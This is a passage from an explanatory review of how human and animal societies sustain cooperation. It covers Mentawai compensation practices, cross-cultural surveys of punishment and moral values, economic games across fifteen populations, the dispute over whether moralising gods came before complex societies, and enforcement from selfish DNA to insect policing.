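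Singh interviewed 95 people in 2017 and collected 444 cases, of which 302 were reliable enough to analyse. No third party made a personal sacrifice to punish the offender in any of the 302. In all 249 cases that ended in payment, the victim, the victim's spouse or close relatives demanded it. In four cases the offender refused to pay, and the victim or the victim's immediate family seized his property.

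Outsiders also helped by mediating, either carrying offers between the two sides or leading a meeting. About half of the 217 cases with enough information involved a mediator. In one case, a man's deer trap killed the only cow in the area. The cow's owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, pigs and much else. About 30 people attended a meeting, where two local officials kept order and persuaded the owner's family to drop their demand for the chainsaw and one of the cows. The owner's eldest son accepted because he wanted good relations with the other clan. The officials had no apparent power to enforce the agreement.

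About three-quarters of the unofficial mediators belonged to neither side's clan. Singh and Garfield got about as many outsiders when they simulated disputes between clans in which people chose elders at random, so the high share isn't evidence that people look for neutral outsiders. The Mentawai seem to choose shamans and senior elders for their standing, and many of them happen to come from other clans.

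Singh and Garfield think that *tulou* payments mainly repair the relationship between two parties. If so, people should demand payment more when that relationship is fragile. Consistent with this, the odds of payment were about 44% lower when both sides belonged to the same clan, where kinship and past favours already hold people together. But Singh and Garfield acknowledge that relatives may just be more lenient with each other. People also sometimes paid when they thought they had done nothing wrong, which is a clearer sign that payment repairs relationships. For example, a woman left a token of her visit in another community during a burial, which was acceptable at home but offensive there, and her brothers paid to appease the offended party.

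The system does not always work, since 17% of offences led to no payment. Quieter sanctions, such as neighbours avoiding an offender who refuses to pay, would also be hard to detect through interviews. Singh and Garfield excluded cases that ended in something other than payment or non-payment, such as a counter-attack. This could have removed some violent punishments from the 302, although they report no direct third-party punishment among the full 444 either. One participant described the coordinated killing of an offender elsewhere in southern Siberut.

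The biggest difference from the Turkana may be that a stolen pig harms one household, while cowardice on a raid endangers everyone on it. The age-mates who beat a coward may therefore be his victims too. Singh and Garfield suggest that the Mentawai might also punish free riders collectively if they fought large wars. When 50 or more Mentawai men move a house together, the few people who benefit are responsible for compensating them, so there is no common good for a lazy worker to exploit.

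Other cases show a similar preference for compensation. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh compare the Mentawai with the Nuer, who herd cattle in South Sudan, and the Kiowa, mounted foragers of North America. Third parties punished only 6.6% of the recorded Kiowa offences. More often, offenders made amends to their victims, and ceremonies helped to restore goodwill. Wiessner found that, among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties took part in customary courts in many ways, including helping to pay compensation, but rarely punished anyone.

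### Sanctions in 60 societies

A larger survey seems to contradict this picture. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues searched a database of ethnographies on 60 mostly non-industrial societies, one from each of 60 regions. They selected passages that the database had indexed under subjects such as social control, offences and sanctions. At least two people coded each of 3,961 passages. They counted a society as having a type of punishment if at least two passages clearly described it.

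| Who punishes | Societies with this type | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 67% | Less common where technology, work and government are more specialised |
| Anyone other than the victim | 94% | No strong pattern |
| Members of the community or its institutions, for the community | 93% of those with third-party punishment | Somewhat more common where technology, work and government are more specialised |
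| Relatives of the victim | 39% of those with third-party punishment | Somewhat more common where kinship organises more of social life |
| Friends or allies of the victim | 9% of those with third-party punishment | Less common where food production is more intensive |

Zachary Garfield worked on both this survey and the Mentawai study, but much of the contrast between them comes from their different definitions. The survey defines a third party as anyone but the victim, so a brother who demands payment for his sister is a third-party punisher, whereas the Mentawai study classes him as an aggrieved party. The survey also counts any penalty for an offence, including ridicule, as punishment. By its definitions, some *tulou* payments would be third-party punishment on behalf of kin.

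The 94% is also the share of societies with any third-party punishment, and doesn't measure how often they use it. A society counts if it has two passages about such punishment, which can describe actual events or how people say punishment should work. The search itself favoured passages about punishment. The sample also includes societies with state courts and police, such as Korea and Taiwan. In a preliminary check of 1,176 texts describing punishment on behalf of the community, 38% involved institutions, 27% did not, and the rest were unclear or mixed.

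Even so, the survey is good evidence that bystanders in stateless societies sometimes punish. Garfield and colleagues cite the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, whose camps use ridicule, ostracism and occasionally force, and the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, whose communities executed dangerous offenders. Both accounts resemble what Boehm described. Most of the community punishment in the survey was collective, as one would expect from Guala's argument.

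Garfield and colleagues found more punishment on behalf of the community in larger communities, but the link disappeared when they controlled for specialisation, intensive food production and the importance of kinship. Specialisation was still modestly associated with such punishment. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation went with about 20% higher odds that a passage described it, though the 90% interval just included no effect. Specialised roles such as judge and chief may therefore matter more than community size.

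Mediation is also widespread. Singh and Garfield cite a study of 59 societies in which resolving conflicts was leaders' most common function, found in 78% of the societies. Garfield and colleagues report from a similar study that leaders punished people in about half of the societies. A society can use both, and a leader may order a beating after first mediating.

### Who benefits from the rules?

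Many rules benefit the whole group, for example by limiting theft or making men fight. Their spread needs an explanation, because each person does best by breaking the rule while everyone else keeps it.

One proposed explanation is cultural group selection, in which groups with useful customs grow, conquer others or attract imitators, so those customs become more common if groups keep them long enough. Many models of this process begin with the finding that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, useful or not, if people also punish those who fail to enforce it. Competition between groups then determines which rules survive. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review, argues that the theory may be needed to explain large ventures such as war and irrigation, but not food sharing among foragers. It also notes that obeying a rule enforced by punishment is usually in a person's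 own interest.

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, object that these models usually ignore who makes the rules. In their alternative, self-interested enforcement, people try to make others behave in ways that benefit themselves, and some have more power to do so. Rules favour the powerful where power is unequal, but where it is roughly equal, people agree on rules that benefit most of them and enforce those rules together. Rules that help the group can therefore arise without any competition between groups. They give the example of Cheyenne chiefs who settled a quarrel over a borrowed horse, then banned borrowing without permission and made whipping the punishment.

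| Question | If competition between groups decides | If self-interested enforcers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules last? | Those that help the group to outcompete others | Those that suit the people best able to enforce them |
| When do rules change? | When groups conquer, replace or imitate each other | When power shifts, or enforcers learn of a rule that suits them better |
| Do groups copy a more successful neighbour? | Usually | Only if its rules also suit the enforcers |

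Several historical comparisons fit the second column. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, villages in some networks considered themselves equals, and compensation for an offence was the same whatever the victim's rank. In others a chief ruled, and an offence against a high-ranking person required more compensation. On merchant ships, captains hired by the owners could legally use force, and the rules favoured them. Pirates owned their ships jointly and had more democratic rules. State legislatures in the American South copied racial segregation laws from one another, although the laws oppressed a large part of the population.

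But Singh and colleagues chose most of these examples to illustrate their theory, so the examples are not a fair test of it. Their definition of self-interest is also broad enough to include prestige and social relationships, so one can nearly always find something an enforcer gained.

The best quantitative evidence for cultural group selection comes from northern Kenya. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew compared the norms of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. If competition between groups with different norms shaped cooperation, people should cooperate more with groups whose norms resemble their own. The researchers measured how much norms differed between groups with *F*<sub>ST</sub>, an index from genetics that is 0 when two groups have the same mix of norms and 1 when they share none.

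Differences in raiding norms had the strongest effect. In the fitted model, a 0.05 rise in that index cut the odds of cooperation by about 62%. The same rise for cultural markers, which show what group a person belongs to, cut them by about 26%, and differences in other kinds of norms had no significant effect. Handley and Mathew see this as a sign that competition between groups has acted most strongly on norms of war, though they had not predicted which norms would matter. Causation could also run the other way, if groups that already cooperate copy each other's customs.

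The two processes can also work together. In the Chinese state of Qin, the statesman Shang Yang's reforms weakened the slave-owning aristocracy and helped a rising class of landlords. They also let the state mobilise far more resources for war, and Qin went on to conquer its neighbours and found the first unified Chinese empire. Conquest thus spread rules that self-interest may have produced.

The Turkana evidence could fit either explanation. Sanctions against cowardice help them compete with neighbouring peoples, as cultural group selection predicts. But the men who beat a coward may have to fight beside him on the next raid, so they also have a selfish reason to make him braver. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find a rule that helps the group but leaves the people who enforce it worse off.

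## Human societies compared: fairness, punishment and shared moral rules

A good way to test whether the scale of a society affects how its members treat strangers and cheats is to measure the same behaviour in the same way in many societies. Case studies such as those of the Turkana, who beat cowards, and the Mentawai, who demand payment for stolen pigs, cannot show this because they used different methods and looked at different offences. Because all the participants are human, measuring many societies also avoids the problem of comparing people with bees.

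### Three games for strangers

Researchers often use three games to study how people treat strangers. The players divide real money, do not know who the others are and play only once. Suppose the sum to divide, called the stake, is $100.

In the dictator game, Player 1 decides how much of the stake to give to Player 2, and the game ends. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, so researchers use the size of the gift to measure fairness.

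In the ultimatum game, Player 2 can refuse Player 1's offer. If Player 1 offers $10 of $100 and Player 2 accepts, Player 1 keeps $90 and Player 2 gets $10. If Player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Refusing a positive offer always loses Player 2 money, so researchers count it as punishment. Offers in this game are a less pure measure of fairness, because Player 1 may be generous only to avoid a refusal.

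The third-party punishment game adds a Player 3, who receives $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from Player 1. Player 2 makes no decisions. If Player 1 gives Player 2 $10 and Player 3 doesn't punish, the three finish with $90, $10 and $50. If Player 3 punishes, they finish with $60, $10 and $40.

Before they learn the offer, players who can punish state which of the possible offers, in steps of 10%, they would punish. A player's minimum acceptable offer is the lowest one they would leave unpunished. For someone who would punish offers of 0% and 10% but nothing higher, it is 20%.

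### Fifteen populations

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used these games to test two explanations of why people in large societies are often fair to strangers. The first is that people evolved to cooperate with relatives and long-term partners in small groups, and now mistakenly treat strangers the same way. The second is that societies could grow only as they developed norms for dealing with strangers. If the second is right, people should be fairer to strangers in societies that depend more on trading with them.

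The team tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane gardeners and foragers in Bolivia, Samburu herders in Kenya, workers in the Ghanaian capital Accra and residents of a small community in Missouri. Most populations supplied about 30 pairs or trios for each game. The stake was a day's local wage, and everyone also received a fifth of a day's wage for taking part. The researchers explained the games to each person individually and checked their understanding.

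Henrich and colleagues measured how much people depended on markets by calculating the percentage of calories each household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, then averaging it across each community. This measure, which they call market integration, was 0% for the Hadza and 100% in Accra and Missouri. They also recorded the size of each community, usually a village.

People who buy more of their food don't always live in larger communities. The Orma, herders in Kenya, bought 72% of their calories but lived in communities of about 125 people. The Gusii, Kenyan farmers, bought only 28% and lived in communities of about 4,000. The study could therefore partly separate two kinds of scale: dealing with strangers and living among many people.

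### Fairness and markets

Henrich and colleagues fitted a separate model of offers for each game. For the dictator game, the model in simplified form was

offer = *a* + 0.17*M* + 6.4*R* + other effects,

where the offer is a percentage of the stake, *a* is a constant and *M* is market integration in percent. *R* is 1 for a Christian or Muslim and 0 for anyone else. The other effects cover age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

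| Game | Rise in offer for 20 points more market integration | Rise in offer for a Christian or Muslim | Rise from no market food and a local religion to all market food and a world religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 3.4 points | 6.4 points (*p* = 0.08) | About 23 points |
| Ultimatum | 2.0 points | 10.4 points (*p* < 0.001) | About 20 points |
| Third-party punishment | 2.2 points | 0.5 points (*p* = 0.88) | About 11 points |

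The link with markets was statistically significant in all three games. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% across the populations, and market integration alone accounted for 52% of that variation. The clearest exceptions were the Au and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, who gave fairly generously but bought little food. Individual offers varied much more, and the dictator-game model explained only 10% of that variation even with all the other factors included.

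Populations with little market trade generally offered less. This is evidence against the idea that city dwellers are fair to strangers only because they mistake them for kin or old friends, since foragers should then make the same mistake and offer as much. Market trade does not fully explain the offers, however, because even the least generous population gave away about a quarter of the stake on average.

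The evidence on religion is weaker. Religion had no clear effect in the third-party game, and 89% of the sample was Christian or Muslim. The rest, including all the Hadza, came from only a few populations. The effect of religion on offers disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between continents, and they call their conclusions about religion tentative.

### Punishment and community size

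People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. For an otherwise average person, the models predict that the most common minimum acceptable offer is 0% in a community of 50 people, which means punishing nobody. In a community of 5,000 it is 50%, which means punishing any offer below an even split.

Henrich and colleagues had predicted this. They expected that as a community grows, fairness would depend more on people who are willing to punish others even at a loss to themselves, because reputation works less well in larger communities.

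The evidence on community size does not extend to cities. The largest community in the analysis had about 4,600 people, and the team left out Accra because it had recruited workers from small firms there and had no comparable figure for community size. Three other populations did not play the third-party game, so the result for that game is based on 11 populations. Market integration did not predict punishment in the third-party game. In the ultimatum game, people in communities that bought more food accepted lower offers, but only in models that also included community size.

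Results from studies of real punishment are less clear. Garfield and colleagues surveyed sanctions and found that community size no longer predicted punishment once they allowed for other features of a society. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* reports that societies with more cooperative norms tend to favour gossip over physical confrontation when responding to offenders. The game measures whether a private person will pay to punish a stranger, which people in a society with courts and police rarely have to do.

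Player 3's motives are also unclear. In the example, Player 1 starts $40 ahead of Player 3, and punishment cuts the gap to $20. A player who dislikes being behind might therefore punish without caring about Player 2. Raihani and Bshary raise the same doubt about fines in other games.

### What one-shot games can show

The link between markets and fairness is a correlation. People may learn to treat strangers fairly by trading in markets, but those who already do so may also find it easier to trade. Schools, missions or governments could have encouraged both trade and fairness. The link remained after controlling for education, income and wealth, but the study did not follow any community as its trade grew.

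The games also measure only one kind of fairness. Henrich and colleagues used cash and anonymous partners so that players would apply their local norms for dealing with outsiders. A forager who gives little to an unknown partner may still share food generously in camp, so the results do not show that people in small societies care less about fairness in general.

Players may also doubt that they are anonymous or worry about what the experimenter thinks of them. The researchers ran some versions in which the experimenter did not know who had made which decision, and concluded that these worries were unlikely to explain the main findings. Average offers usually fell when the game included a third party who could punish, which remains puzzling because the threat of punishment should make Player 1 more generous.

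The study partly replicated an earlier project in which the team had linked ultimatum-game offers to markets. The team found the same link with a better measure and ten new populations, and reproduced its earlier results in four places it had studied in both projects.

Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, tested the idea with the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups instead of games. Groups that had money and traded with other communities told more stories about helping, trust, guilt and shame, and about moral values that apply to everyone. Comparing neighbouring groups gave tentative evidence that markets cause part of the difference. Folklore shows what people thought about, but not how they behaved. Games and folklore have different weaknesses as evidence, so their agreement makes a real link between markets and fairness to strangers more likely.

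### Seven acts that people call good

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) compares which acts members of different societies consider right. It tests the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. If so, people everywhere should approve of those solutions.

Curry and colleagues took seven solutions to problems of cooperation from evolutionary biology and game theory. Kin selection favours helping relatives. People who gain by acting together need to be loyal to their group, and people who exchange favours need to return them. The other four solutions concern disputes over food, land or mates, in which fighting can harm both sides. Rivals can display their strength until the weaker one gives way, which makes bravery and deference to superiors useful. They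 can also divide what they both want, or leave it with whoever had it first.

The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's main regions, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it described any of the seven acts as good or bad. A third person who did not know the hypothesis then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements through discussion.

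The 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements of the seven acts, and 961 of these were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The coding method makes the near-unanimity less surprising. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and few writers would use such phrases for something people condemn. The categories were also broad enough that reciprocity included revenge and helping the group included going to war for it.

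Fairness was the rarest value, with evidence from only nine of the 60 societies. This is probably because Curry and Mullins counted only the division of something in dispute. The third coder at first counted sharing in general, so marked 148 paragraphs as examples of fairness that the other two had not. Gaps in the record matter too, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies that ethnographers had written more about.

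### Did the theory choose its own evidence?

Curry and colleagues chose the seven acts before they read the texts, so they could not have picked them for their popularity. Their search could show that people approve of these forms of cooperation, but not that morality consists of cooperation, because nobody counted the moral rules about anything else.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes this objection in a comment published with the paper. He argues that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and that no society is likely to accept a stranger punching someone in the face. He also asks why people see cooperation as a duty instead of just liking it, when rats and dogs cooperate presumably without any notion of right and wrong.

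In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban point to rules that seem to make everyone worse off, such as bans on selling kidneys. They also argue that people who share a value can disagree about what it requires. They cite an experiment in which two players had to divide their earnings after one had done three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares.

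Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may concern cooperation after all. Rules about marriage and adultery could settle conflicts over mates, and Hindus may protect cows because they regard the cow as a mother. These explanations are possible, but they make the theory harder to refute. The theory already allows people to condemn a cooperative act that conflicts with a larger form of cooperation. If researchers can also reinterpret any other rule as cooperation, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. In a stronger test, coders who do not know the theory would list every moral rule in a sample of texts, then count how many concern cooperation.

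### Word counts from 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate how often these words indicated that a value was present.

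| Act | Hand-coded as good, 60 societies | Estimated from word counts, 256 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 80% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 90% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 74% |
| Being brave (or generous, in the word counts) | 53% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 78% |

The word counts are a much cruder measure. On the hand-coded paragraphs, the family model identified 110 of the 138 that expressed family values, but it wrongly flagged 469 others. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that the overestimate should be similar in the other 196 societies, because the moral words were about as frequent there.

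The method also cannot distinguish approval from disapproval, so a sentence that praises helping one's family gets the same score as one that condemns it. The second study is therefore evidence that ethnographers discuss these subjects almost everywhere, but does not replicate the finding that people judge the seven acts good.

When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting or idealize aggressive bravery. Another reported that the Navajo do not feel obliged to return gifts, although a different account says they are careful to repay debts. Several peoples admire daring theft, especially from enemies or other villages. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between values, an explanation that fits the admiration for theft better than the !Kung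 case.

### Why agreement reveals little about scale

To show that scale selected a moral value, researchers would have to find it more often, or in a stronger form, in larger societies. Scale cannot explain why a value is present in every society, and such a value cannot explain how small and large societies differ. The seven values may be older than any large society. If all 60 societies inherited them from the same early humans, the societies count as one case, like the marmosets and tamarins.

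Scale could still change how much weight people give to each value. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that some put revenge ahead of peace within the group. Their theory predicts that such priorities depend on the problems a society faces, but they could not test this because they recorded only whether a value was present. In the later study, how people obtained their food accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the use of any of the seven sets of words. That suggests little change with scale, although a change might not show up in word counts.

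These surveys are compatible with the economic games because people in forager camps and market towns may all approve of fairness but disagree about who is entitled to it. If so, large-scale cooperation extended an existing sense of fairness to strangers. The games support this for anonymous dealings in cash. The change is probably cultural, since the differences appear within one species and closely follow how people make a living.

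### Moralising gods

Researchers also dispute whether large societies depended on belief in moralising gods, who watch how people treat each other and punish wrongdoing. *Religion and Morality* describes a theory, developed by the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues, that belief in such gods helped societies grow over the past 12,000 years. Someone who cheats can escape human punishment more easily among strangers than in a small group, where neighbours notice, but a believer still expects a god to see the offence.

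If the theory is right, the belief helped make large-scale cooperation possible and should have appeared before societies became large. If it appeared afterwards, large societies may have favoured it, or the same conditions may have produced both.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, concluded that belief in moralising gods arose after societies became complex. The study covered 414 societies from the past 10,000 years, according to Scimex's *Belief in moral gods didn't bring us together*, and used data from Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. Belief in moralising gods tended to appear only after a society's population had passed about a million. Rituals that standardised religion across large populations usually appeared before that belief did.

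Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) reported in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 490 of the 801 observations in the original analysis (61%) had no information about moralising gods. The original team had treated all 490 as evidence that people did not believe in such gods, without reporting this in the paper. In the 12 regions of the main test, only one observation from before these gods first appeared recorded a known absence. Norenzayan was among the critics, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check their main point in the public data.

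Most of the gaps came from smaller societies, many of which had no writing. In most of the 12 regions, the first record of moralising gods dates from about the same century as the first writing. In Hawaii, that record dates from the arrival of Europeans, who wrote down what Hawaiians believed, although the belief was probably much older. Conquest also distorted the data, because the databank gave a region the population of any large empire that took it over. The recorded population of the Deccan in India therefore grew from a few thousand to many millions within a century.

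The main test compared how fast social complexity rose in the seven centuries before and after moralising gods first appeared. Social complexity was a score that combined population, territory, government and other features. Beheim and colleagues repeated the test with small changes:

| Regions | Date of the gods' first appearance | When complexity rose faster |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | As recorded | Before the gods appeared |
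| All 12 | 100 years earlier | After the gods appeared |
| The 6 without conquest or missionaries | As recorded | No significant difference |
| The same 6 | 100 years earlier | No significant difference |
| The same 6 | 300 years earlier | After the gods appeared |

A shift of one century, the smallest unit in the data, reversed the result. Beheim and colleagues estimated that the belief probably existed about 960 years before its first record, so even a 300-year shift would be cautious. Their estimate also depends on a model, because the observations it would need are missing.

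One of the original researchers replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled gods that spread by conquest or contact from societies that were already complex. He argued that correcting this restored the original finding. But the team later retracted the original paper. According to Retraction Watch, the team's own reanalysis had weakened the conclusions.

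The researchers then expanded the databank and changed how they handled missing data. Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) defend their related analysis in *Big Gods and big science*, a reply to critics. They conclude that intense warfare and productive farming drove both social complexity and belief in supernatural punishment for moral offences, so neither complexity nor this belief caused the other.

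Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, criticise every stage of that analysis, from the data to the statistics, and consider the question unresolved. Much of the disagreement is about when a historian can infer that people lacked a belief. Turchin and colleagues point to 210 pages of historical narratives that support their judgements, which they say their critics seem not to have consulted. Explaining each inference is much better than treating every gap in the record as evidence that a belief was absent. But historians can still mistake missing evidence for missing belief in societies that left no texts, and those societies matter most for working out what came first.

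Larger societies tend to have moralising gods, whichever came first. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* cites a study of nearly 600 societies in which belief in such gods was more likely in complex societies, but also where resources were scarce and the climate was unstable. According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, studies of this kind have biases beyond missing data. For instance, some older databases count a god as moralising only if it is also a creator.

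Comparing related cultures avoids some of these problems. *Pulotu*, a paper on a database of Austronesian religions, describes how researchers apply the family-tree method to cultures using a tree of their languages. They can then test, without ancient texts, whether a belief arose before or after political complexity. A 2015 study of Austronesian societies, which Beheim and colleagues cite, used this approach and found that belief in a broad range of supernatural punishments came before political complexity, but belief in moralising creator gods did not. The answer may therefore depend partly on whether the theory requires a powerful god or only that people expect spirits or ancestors to punish wrongdoing.

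## Which traits recur across the cases and which do not

Human societies are the only one of the six cases with good evidence for all five traits. The table summarizes the evidence for each case. A row gets a positive mark if at least one of its species has the trait, so the marks do not apply to every species of bee or monkey.

| Case | Unrequested helping | Reciprocity | Fairness | Punishment or policing | Loyalty to the group, hostility to outsiders |
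|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees and wasps | Observation | Absent | Absent | Experiment | Observation |
| Ants | Experiment | Absent | Absent | Experiment | Experiment |
| Cooperative breeders and vampire bats | Experiment | Observation | Untested | Disputed | Untested |
| Monkeys and apes | Experiment | Observation | Disputed | Observation | Observation |
| Dolphins and whales | Observation | Disputed | Untested | Untested | Observation |
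| Human societies | Experiment | Experiment | Experiment | Experiment | Observation |

"Experiment" means researchers have shown the trait in a controlled test, and "observation" means records of natural behaviour support it. "Disputed" means results conflict or fit another explanation equally well. "Absent" means the animals appear to lack the trait or an ability it requires, and "untested" means researchers did not look for the trait in any of the studies used for the table.

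The "absent" marks for reciprocity in insects rest on the workers' inability to recognise one another as individuals, not on direct tests.

### The traits one by one

Unrequested helping appears in every case, but it does not seem to depend on large groups. Marmosets and tamarins, which live in small families, give food more readily than chimpanzees, whose communities can have 200 members. The best predictor of the trait among primates is shared care of young, and among ants it may be the risk of injury. Scale has more to do with who receives the help. In most of the animal cases, the recipient is a relative, a familiar companion or a nestmate with the colony's scent. Only people regularly help individuals who are none of these.

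The evidence for reciprocity is best for starlings, vampire bats, primates and people, which recognise their partners and meet them again. It seems to be missing from the insect colonies, which are by far the largest animal societies in the table. If large numbers favoured reciprocity, it should be most common in the largest societies.

Fairness is clearly established only in people, though bonobos may share part of it. Social insects show that a very large society can do without it, since their policing protects one female's near-monopoly on reproduction. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that an insect that coerces its nestmates usually benefits through its relatives, whereas a vertebrate that punishes a partner usually benefits directly. This may explain why coercion more often supports fairness among non-relatives. A worker bee can gain from an arrangement that leaves her with no young,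 because her mother's young carry some of her genes, but an unrelated partner that gets nothing has no such reason to stay.

Loyalty to the group is widespread, partly by definition, because animals that helped outsiders as readily as each other would hardly count as a group. Hostility to outsiders is more informative because some cooperative groups lack it. Neighbouring bonobo groups groom each other, some wood ant nests exchange workers, and sperm whale clans keep apart without any known fighting. Hostility seems to depend more on whether neighbours compete for the same things than on group size.

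The traits also do not always occur together. Marmosets give freely but show little sign of objecting to unequal rewards. Even in people, readiness to punish is not a reliable sign of a cooperative character. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment with a common fund in which free riders punished others as much as contributors did. In another study, people who rejected unfair offers were no more generous in other games than other people were.

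### Enforcement from genomes to societies

Punishment or policing has a positive mark in four of the six rows. Ågren and colleagues make the much broader claim that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life. They start by distinguishing "fraternal" alliances between relatives, such as the cells of a body or the workers of a hive, from "egalitarian" alliances between non-relatives, such as the genes in a genome, or a plant and its pollinator. Kin selection can explain cooperation only in fraternal alliances.

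Ågren and colleagues at first expected shared interests to explain the rest, because the genes in a genome depend on the same organism and none should gain by harming it. But shared interests were evidently not enough to stop transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and often harm the organism. About half of human DNA comes from these elements.

In many such cases, other genes evolved to suppress the selfish ones. A transposable element called the P element spread through American fruit flies in the twentieth century, and in less than 40 years the flies evolved a way to silence it. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, kills male eggs in the great eggfly butterfly and can reduce males to a few percent of the population. A gene that keeps males alive can then spread within a few generations.

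Partners of different species also enforce cooperation. Fig trees can drop fruits that contain a wasp's larvae if the wasp did not pollinate the tree. In the fig species that do this most readily, more of the wasps carry pollen. Similarly, fewer workers try to lay eggs in bee and wasp species with more effective policing.

To compare such different cases, Ågren and colleagues define enforcement mathematically. Suppose an individual has *n* partners. Let *z*<sub>*i*</sub> be how selfishly partner *i* behaves, and *β*<sub>*i*</sub> how much that partner's behaviour matters to the individual. The selfishness that the individual experiences is

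*y* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>*n*</sub>*z*<sub>*n*</sub>.

An action is enforcement if it lowers *y*, the selfishness an individual experiences, and evolved at least partly for that reason. Suppose an individual has two equally important partners, one selfish (*z* = 1) and one not (*z* = 0), so *y* is 0.5. It can lower *y* to 0.1 through partner choice, by moving 90% of its dealings to the cooperative partner. It can also keep both partners and make the selfish one behave better, which lowers *y* to 0.1 if that partner's *z* falls to 0.2. Ågren and colleagues call this partner manipulation, which includes punishment, policing and reciprocity.

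They then built six mathematical models. The models cover molecules copying themselves in an early cell, symbionts in early complex cells, cells that can become cancerous, animals competing to breed in a group, a host with its symbiont, and a plant with its pollinator. Without enforcement, selfishness evolved in all six and harmed the whole. When enforcement could also evolve, it did under a wide range of conditions, and selfishness fell. If enforcement greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness, it was weaker or did not evolve.

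The early cell shows why enforcement can succeed where self-restraint fails. A molecule that copies itself more slowly helps the cell, but it bears the whole loss and shares the gain with its rivals. In the model, the molecules' shared interest in the cell is too weak to produce much restraint but strong enough to favour molecules that slow their rivals' copying. Once most molecules do this, selfish copying brings much less advantage. The same logic applies to a hive, where workers gain more by stopping each other's egg-laying than by giving up their own.

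Such results depend on a model's assumptions. An earlier model by Steven Frank suggested that policing would evolve to suppress cheating completely where relatedness is low. Critics thought some of its assumptions made policing too likely to evolve, and El Mouden, West and Gardner relaxed these in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*. Ågren and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fitting each model to a particular biological case, but they acknowledge that no general theory of enforcement covers all the cases.

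The thesis is also hard to refute by observation. Ågren and colleagues argue that the most effective enforcement is the least visible, because cheating is rare where it always fails. That is reasonable, but it means that without an experiment, we can't tell whether a peaceful group enforces cooperation well or doesn't need to enforce it.

### What survives a narrower definition

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, accepted that enforcement is central to cooperation but objected to defining it broadly. They argued that, in ordinary language, enforcement means using force on another for one's own benefit. They also thought it essential to distinguish between making others cooperate by harming them and doing so by helping them.

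Ågren, Davies and Foster replied to their critics that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites. They also argued that help and harm can have the same effect. A host can make a useful gut bacterium more common by feeding it or by poisoning its competitors.

The reply is convincing about the word, since a technical term can have any clear meaning, but less convincing about the difference between help and harm. Ågren and colleagues say that their review already separated the two, but its main categories, partner choice and partner manipulation, each include both rewards and harms. The difference also matters more in animals than in bacteria, because an animal that is attacked can strike back, while one that loses a partner's favour has nobody to fight. Raihani and Bshary report that punishment among people often provokes retaliation, and that in several experiments it made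 its targets less cooperative.

If enforcement includes reciprocity and partner choice, it almost inevitably appears in every case, because nearly any response that reduces the benefit of selfishness counts. A narrower definition would include only actions that harm selfish members or undo what they have done. The silencing of selfish DNA and egg-eating by bees, wasps and ants both meet this definition. The insect evidence is particularly good because it includes experiments, comparisons between species, and cases of colonies that stopped policing when they lost their queen.

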